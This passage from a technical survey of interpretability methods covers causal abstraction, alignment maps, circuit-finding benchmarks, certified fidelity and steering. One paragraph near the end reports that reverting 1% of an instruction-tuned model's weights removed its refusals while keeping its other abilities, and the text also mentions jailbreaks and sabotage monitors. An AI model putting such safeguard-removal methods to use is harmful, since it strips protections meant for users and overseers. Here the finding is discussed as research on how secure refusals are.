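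The translation is reversible, and every intervention in the new description corresponds to an operation on the original circuit. But some of these operations are odd, such as setting "the first pair is equal" to true, which means fixing D₁ and rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether such a circuit implements the two-step algorithm. They connect the problem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement one. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of admissible translations should depend on what we want explanations for, especially prediction and generalisation.

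If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but they cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols this way, with direction giving the symbol and magnitude giving its position. Linear maps can also be too permissive, as the success of DAS on very wide random networks showed. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

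### Limiting the map's complexity

A less strict approach allows nonlinear maps but accounts for their complexity. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training and even before it began. One-layer and two-layer maps reached that level only later, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So a simple map that works is better evidence than a complex one, and a researcher could report the IIA for each level of complexity.

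*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers who use probes had the same dispute about whether a powerful probe finds information or learns the task. They proposed random-label controls and measures of probe complexity, but these did not settle it. The paper recommends linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the network encodes the property linearly, and otherwise finds no way to avoid a trade-off.

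Limits on complexity can apply to more than the number of layers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations through linear maps, from activations to outputs and back, that can't lengthen any vector and so can't turn a barely detectable difference into a large one. Even with this limit, according to the paper, the alignment between two given causal models is generally not unique.

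Researchers can also prefer simpler algorithms. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to single out one explanation, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one.

### Testing on new kinds of input

The lookup table in the agreement example has a separate entry for every mixed pair of sentences. Fitting a map to some of the entries wouldn't make it correct on the others, so testing it on new inputs should reveal its errors. The nonlinear maps in the IOI experiments passed such a test because the new sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the names were also new, the nonlinear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one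 did reasonably well.

This is the best result so far for any of the proposed remedies that allow nonlinear maps. But the experiment involved only one algorithm, so it shows that testing on new inputs can identify an untrained network, not that it can determine which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with the two formulas, both passed even though the test inputs were new random vectors.

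Requiring alignments to generalise also leads researchers to reject ones that are partly right. The alignment for a city's language rarely worked on new inputs. It came from a version of DAS designed to separate one attribute from the others, but Li and colleagues found that it did so only by collapsing the representation of the attribute it was meant to isolate. To address this, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and therefore which swaps should work.

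### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists work with both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it, several can be equally good.

Explanations that agree on every ordinary input can still lead to different edits. For the agreement network, the direct explanation implies that changing the nearby noun's number inside the network has no effect, whereas the roundabout explanation implies that the same change reverses the verb's number if "the nouns match" is held fixed. Editing the network based on the roundabout explanation would also require φ, which already contains the answers.

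An inexact explanation can also give more useful predictions. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it treats as equal when they aren't. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but under it the exception doesn't count as a mistake. Although the simpler algorithm fits slightly worse, it lets a researcher say that the network misrepresented the pair, and it may predict more in the long run.

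Joshi and colleagues would accept several explanations only if the researcher says which ones the evidence can't distinguish, and under what assumptions. Their example is sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown properties. If the properties vary separately across the pairs, the method provably recovers them up to their order and scale. If the subject and the nearby noun always changed number together, the method could not separate the two.

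Under weaker assumptions, more explanations become indistinguishable. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to learn the simple model's variables from data rather than having a researcher propose them. When the relationships in its simulated data are nonlinear, its method can recover each variable only up to an arbitrary reversible function, and the recovered variables correlate less well with the true ones. A score that allows for nonlinear relationships stayed at 0.79 with 64 low-level variables and 0.70 with 16. Other scores that should also allow for them were not consistent with this result, and the paper does not explain why.

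### Which changes of description an explanation should survive

Each of these restrictions on φ implies a view about which changes of description matter. A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of reversing the sign of z, which doesn't change |z|. Exact causal abstraction has a very large symmetry. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an abstraction of one model carries over to any version of that model with reversibly recoded variables. Carrying it over seems right if the recoding is a rotation, but much less so if it is a lookup table.

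Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose that a model is interpretable to a particular user if it satisfies four conditions:

- **Inference equivariance.** Translating the input into the user's terms and letting the user predict the output gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
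- **Information invariance.** A much smaller description of the input can replace the input without losing anything relevant to the output. For agreement, the subject's number is enough.
- **Concept-closure invariance.** Translation preserves which things a word applies to. "Black" can become "noir" but not "un", and the model's "plural" has to cover the same sentences as the user's.
- **Structural invariance.** The model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

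The second condition makes the first one practical to check. A 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to compare one by one, but a description with three yes-or-no concepts has only eight.

The fourth condition makes the verdict depend on the user. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that computes XOR, a student who can reason only with weighted sums, and a researcher who can also handle a term that switches on when both inputs are true. The model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The roundabout algorithm for agreement has the same form as XOR, so the student would have to reject it while the researcher could accept it, even though the network is the same.

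Barbiero and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that interpretability depends too much on users and tasks to be defined mathematically. They reply that three of their four conditions already refer to a user. The second is that four conditions may not be enough. They reply that researchers can add more, and so concede that sufficiency is still a hypothesis. The third is that the mathematics is unfamiliar, and they reply that each condition also has an intuitive version.

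Another problem is that none of the four conditions requires intervening on a network's activations. The roundabout algorithm predicts every verb correctly, so it meets the first condition. Barbiero and colleagues agree that predicting a model's outputs isn't the same as understanding its internal behaviour, and they rely on structural invariance for the latter. Structural invariance works for models designed around named concepts and simple rules, but it disqualifies sparse autoencoders and models that use an unrestricted deep network to get from concepts to outputs. It is therefore more useful for designing new models than for choosing between two explanations of an existing one.

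The third condition also conflicts with a warning from Joshi and colleagues that people who look for familiar concepts in a network risk projecting them onto structure that doesn't match. Describing that structure accurately may, they say, require new words. An explanation that used such words would fail concept-closure invariance until the user had learned them.

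## Whether intervention methods can be ranked on a common scale

How intervention methods rank depends on the goal, and researchers designed them for different goals. All the methods in the table leave the network's weights and everything upstream of the intervened component unchanged. The last column lists what else each method holds fixed.

| Method | Names a property? | Use of the input distribution D | Needs paired inputs? | Holds fixed |
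|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | no | only to average the effect | no | nothing |
| Mean ablation | no | to compute the average activation | no | nothing |
| Resample ablation | no | to draw the replacement | no | the component's usual range of activations |
| Optimal ablation | no | to fit the least damaging constant | no | nothing |
| Interchange intervention | only through the choice of pairs | to draw the base and source | yes | whatever the component encodes alike for both inputs |
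| DAS | yes, as a variable in a causal model | to train directions on pairs | yes | the activation outside the learned directions |
| INLP | yes | to train the probes | no | the part of the activation that the probes ignore |
| AlterRep | yes | to train the probes | no | the same part as INLP |
| Gradient edit | yes | to train the probe | no | nothing, unless penalties protect other properties |
| Steering | usually | to find the vector, often from two groups' averages | no | the activation at right angles to the vector |

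No score introduced so far applies to every method in the table. Canby and colleagues' completeness and selectivity require a named property, so they can't rate an ablation. Li and Janson's comparison favours the ablation that does the least damage, which makes no sense for an edit meant to change the answer. Benchmarks avoid the problem by scoring several methods on the same task.

### Benchmarks for finding a variable

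Two benchmarks from 2024 compared methods on narrow sets of tasks. CausalGym used grammatical tasks such as subject-verb agreement and scored methods by how strongly their edits changed the model's choice of word. DAS scored higher than the other methods, including probes. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing others.

*MIB* includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. A researcher runs a model on "Paris is on the continent of" and swaps in some features from a run on another city. The answer should change to the other city's continent if the swap targets the continent, but stay "Europe" if it targets the country. Half of the prompts ask about the targeted attribute, so a method that copied everything or did nothing would get about half of the prompts right. The score therefore rewards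 completeness and selectivity together. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS scored 58–75% on average across layers, depending on the attribute, while copying the whole activation scored 47–53%.

The benchmark also has four-option multiple-choice questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The causal model first finds the position of the right option, then outputs its letter. The table gives the IIA for the position and letter variables in Gemma-2-2B. Masking means learning which coordinates or sparse autoencoder features to swap.

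| Method | Letter: average over layers | Letter: best layer | Position: average over layers | Position: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95% | 97% | 77% | 93% |
| Masking, raw coordinates | 84% | 99% | 63% | 84% |
| Masking, autoencoder features | 73% | 90% | 51% | 65% |
| Whole activation | 61% | 100% | 44% | 77% |

DAS has the highest average score across layers, but copying the whole activation is the best way to change the letter when each method is scored only at its best layer. Some layers hold the letter without the position, so a method doesn't need to separate the two there. The average includes layers that hold both, which favors methods that can separate them. DAS also has an advantage because it is the only method compared here that learns its directions from the causal model. Autoencoder features did no better than raw coordinates on most tasks.

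A low score can mean that the method failed or that the causal model is wrong. For two-digit addition, the hypothesised variable is whether to carry a one. If a researcher takes the value of this variable from 30 + 47 and puts it into 17 + 25, the answer should change from 42 to 32. DAS achieved an average IIA of 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma, where every method performed at chance. Llama and Gemma may not have a carry variable, or may encode it nonlinearly. If they don't have one, a higher score would only show that a method is better at producing an effect that the model's own computation lacks.

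*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. One team improved the scores for finding variables, partly by using nonlinear maps. But flexible maps can align a network with an algorithm it doesn't use, so a higher IIA from such a map is weak evidence that the method is better.

### Benchmarks for finding a circuit

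The other half of *MIB* rates methods that find circuits. Each method scores the connections between components. The benchmark keeps a share k of them and overwrites the rest with values from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different right answer. Let m be the margin between the scores of the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

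f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every connection overwritten. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and estimates two areas:

- Circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, where higher is better.
- Circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, where 0 is best.

Researchers had used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding every part that matters, including those that make the right answer less likely. CPR suits the first aim and CMD the second. Suppose one method's circuits have f = 1 at every size, and another's have f = 1.5 at every size below 100% because they leave out harmful parts. The second method is better on CPR (1.5 against 1, where higher is better), but the first is better on CMD (0 against 0.5, where lower is better).

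The best of the original methods on average, by both measures, was a form of attribution patching. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, and this version averages the gradients at five points between the two inputs. On the IOI task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B it had a CMD of 0.02, while measuring every swap exactly gave 0.49. The exact method may have performed worse because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It may also be because both methods assess each connection separately, so even exact effects needn't predict what happens when many connections change together.

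The 2025 competition had different winners on the two measures. Combining several methods' scores gave the strongest CPR results. Discarding connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others gave especially strong CMD results. Arad and colleagues suggest that this filtering makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. Results also varied between models. A method that traces whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2, as good as any entry, but 0.57 in Qwen, where random circuits had 0.72.

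In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reported first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns one ordering of the components that works for circuits of every size:

1. Give every component a score s, starting at zero.
2. Draw a budget k at random and turn the scores into weights α = σ(s + c), where σ is the logistic function and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k.
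3. Run the network on a base input, replacing each component's value with α times its own value plus 1 − α times its value on the source input.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the margin for the base input's answer, then repeat with a new budget.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes and tasks, the circuits recover 5.6 times as much of the margin as the whole network does. CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in CPR but not in CMD. These circuits would therefore have an average CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than that of random circuits. They may be very good at showing which components promote an answer, but they don't reproduce the network's behaviour.

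Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. Values of f above 1 at some sizes can offset values below 1 at others, and circuits that contain more than half of the network account for half of the area. A random ordering gets about 0.25 from that range. They propose compactness instead, which is the share of inputs for which the right answer still beats the counterfactual one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. Compactness never exceeds 1, and the range from 0.1% to 1% of the network counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. But a change in the margin doesn't affect compactness unless it changes the answer.

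### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Researchers noticed early that results depend on how an intervention is carried out. Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that causal tracing is very sensitive to the amount of noise added. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can still recover the right answer, so there is little left to restore. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that measures of a circuit's faithfulness depend on the ablation method. Asiaee notes that this makes studies hard to compare.

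The table gives 2025 benchmark results for three replacement values used to find circuits by attribution patching, without averaging gradients. The first four columns of scores are for the IOI task. The last column is for a network that the benchmark's designers trained to contain a known circuit. It measures how well the method ranks the true connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

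| Replacement value | GPT-2: CMD | GPT-2: CPR | Qwen: CMD | Qwen: CPR | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

(GPT-2's CMD of 0.03 and CPR of 1.20 can't describe the same circuits, so the evaluation must have selected connections differently for each measure.)

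Counterfactual values are best by CMD for both models. By CPR, they are best for GPT-2 but worst for Qwen. *MIB* acknowledges that counterfactual values have an advantage, because the final test also overwrites connections with them. They don't have this advantage when the task is to find a known circuit, and there they do slightly worse than the others. However, that test uses only one artificial network, and the differences are small.

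A method's ranking could also depend on the choice of counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a second prompt with different names in the same pattern reveals where the model represents the names, while a prompt in which no name occurs twice, such as "John and Mary ... Alice", reveals which components depend on the repetition. A method could be good at finding one set of components and poor at finding the other.

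Training can supply a replacement value for missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. It therefore has a trained representation of "no information at this position", so masking a word to measure its effect gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2–16 times as much computation. But masking a word doesn't provide a neutral value for an attention head, and most researchers want to study models that already exist.

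### Certified interventional fidelity

Asiaee's certified interventional fidelity, published in July 2026, leaves the choice of measure to the researcher, but requires the researcher to state it and puts bounds on the sampling error. The quantity to estimate is

θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x from D and interventions i from Π.

Π is the distribution of interventions, for example one that swaps each unit with probability p. Y is any score between 0 and 1. To test a simpler model, the researcher can set Y to 1 if its answer differs from the network's and 0 otherwise, so its fidelity is F = 1 − θ. For activation patching, Y is the share of the behaviour that the patch restores,

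(g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g measures the behaviour in each run. Any value below 0 counts as 0 and any value above 1 counts as 1. Unlike in CPR, an excessive effect on one input can't make up for a weak effect on another.

The procedure is:

1. State D, Π, Y and the claim to certify, such as F ≥ 0.90.
2. Draw an input and an intervention, carry out the test and record Y.
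3. Update a confidence interval for θ.
4. Stop when the whole interval supports the claim, or when the computing budget runs out.

Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow this stopping rule. If a researcher checks after every test and stops at a favourable moment, the interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee uses intervals that have at least a 95% probability of containing θ at every check, however many there are. The simpler kind divides the 5% among all possible checks. After n tests it extends on each side of the average by

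√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) and δ = 0.05.

The values of δₙ sum to 0.05. After 5,000 tests, the interval extends 0.046 on each side, compared with 0.019 if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

The second kind of interval comes from an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value v of θ. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and each test multiplies this capital by 1 + λ(Y − v), where λ is a stake chosen before seeing the result Y. If v is the true value, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the capital reaches 20, v is excluded from the interval. This method needs far fewer tests when the results vary little. In 500 simulated evaluations with repeated checking, its 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

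Asiaee applied both kinds to the smaller versions of the digit classifier described earlier. With p = 0.5, none of the 12 versions tested reached a fidelity of 0.90. With p = 0.1, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify the best version at that level, while the simpler method needed 1,141. The ranking also depended on how many units remained. Merging units worked much better than keeping the most variable ones when 64 remained (0.93 against 0.63), but slightly worse when 256 remained (0.984 against 0.990). The choice of Y made no detectable difference up to p = 0.2, but at p = 0.5 counting disagreements gave a fidelity of 0.67 and a version of KL divergence gave 0.58, with intervals that did not overlap.

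On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored 96–97% of the behaviour on average. After 2,000 tests, the simpler intervals extended about 7 percentage points on each side, too wide to distinguish the circuits. The betting intervals extended about 0.5 points on each side, narrow enough to distinguish the 13-head circuit (97.2%) from a 7-head one (95.9%) but not from a 3-head one (96.4%).

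A researcher can also test suspected weak points more often. Asiaee's method corrects for this by weighting each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the researcher's sampling. This keeps the estimate valid, but the strategy didn't reduce the number of tests needed. Showing that one version's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with sampling guided by earlier failures. Certifying another version at 0.90 took 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with guided sampling.

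Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions. Certification can show whether one method outperforms another on a stated measure, but not whether that measure captures the network's mechanism.

### Steering and practical usefulness

Another approach is to rank methods by whether they do something useful. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to write about it. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether it follows the instruction and on whether it includes the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean,

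3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

Methods ranked differently on detecting concepts than on steering. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept was among the best detectors. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. The steering score rewards control of the output by any means, so prompting could rank first even though it doesn't intervene on a component of the network.

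Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by comparing each feature's activity on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the tags users had given those posts. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. On several sites' topics, the features scored close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but below prompting.

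This comparison may favor the features. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the original ones, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but its score comes from the original concepts. Still, the result shows that the earlier ranking partly reflected poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some responses that matched the requested topic, so the ranking may partly depend on the judge.

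Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers improve their methods against measurable practical tasks instead of aiming mainly to explain a model's behaviour. Practical tests can show whether a method is useful without establishing which causal model is right. For example, Arora and colleagues adapted their method to a model's weights and found that returning 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before instruction training removed its refusals and preserved its other abilities. This result is useful for assessing how secure those refusals are, whether or not those weights are the only mechanism for refusal.

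Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a measurable stand-in for the real goal may not carry over to new inputs. For example, an edit that changes refusal on the tested prompts may fail on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). They cite accurate probes whose directions didn't reliably steer the model, and circuits that failed when the inputs changed. They think causal analysis complements practical tests by specifying the conditions under which a result should generalise.

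Supporters of practical tests can partly meet this objection by using new inputs, as the 2025 benchmark does with new names in its private IOI test. But researchers can only test the kinds of change they think of, and a monitor for rare sabotage has to work on cases that nobody has collected. Causal scores alone don't solve this problem, because IIA, CPR and certified fidelity are also averages over chosen inputs. But a causal claim implies what should happen on other inputs, which a success rate for steering on one set of sentences does not. For example, if a direction in BERT encodes the subject's number, editing it should change the verb with new nouns and in longer sentences, and should have no effect on a past-tense verb such as "waved".
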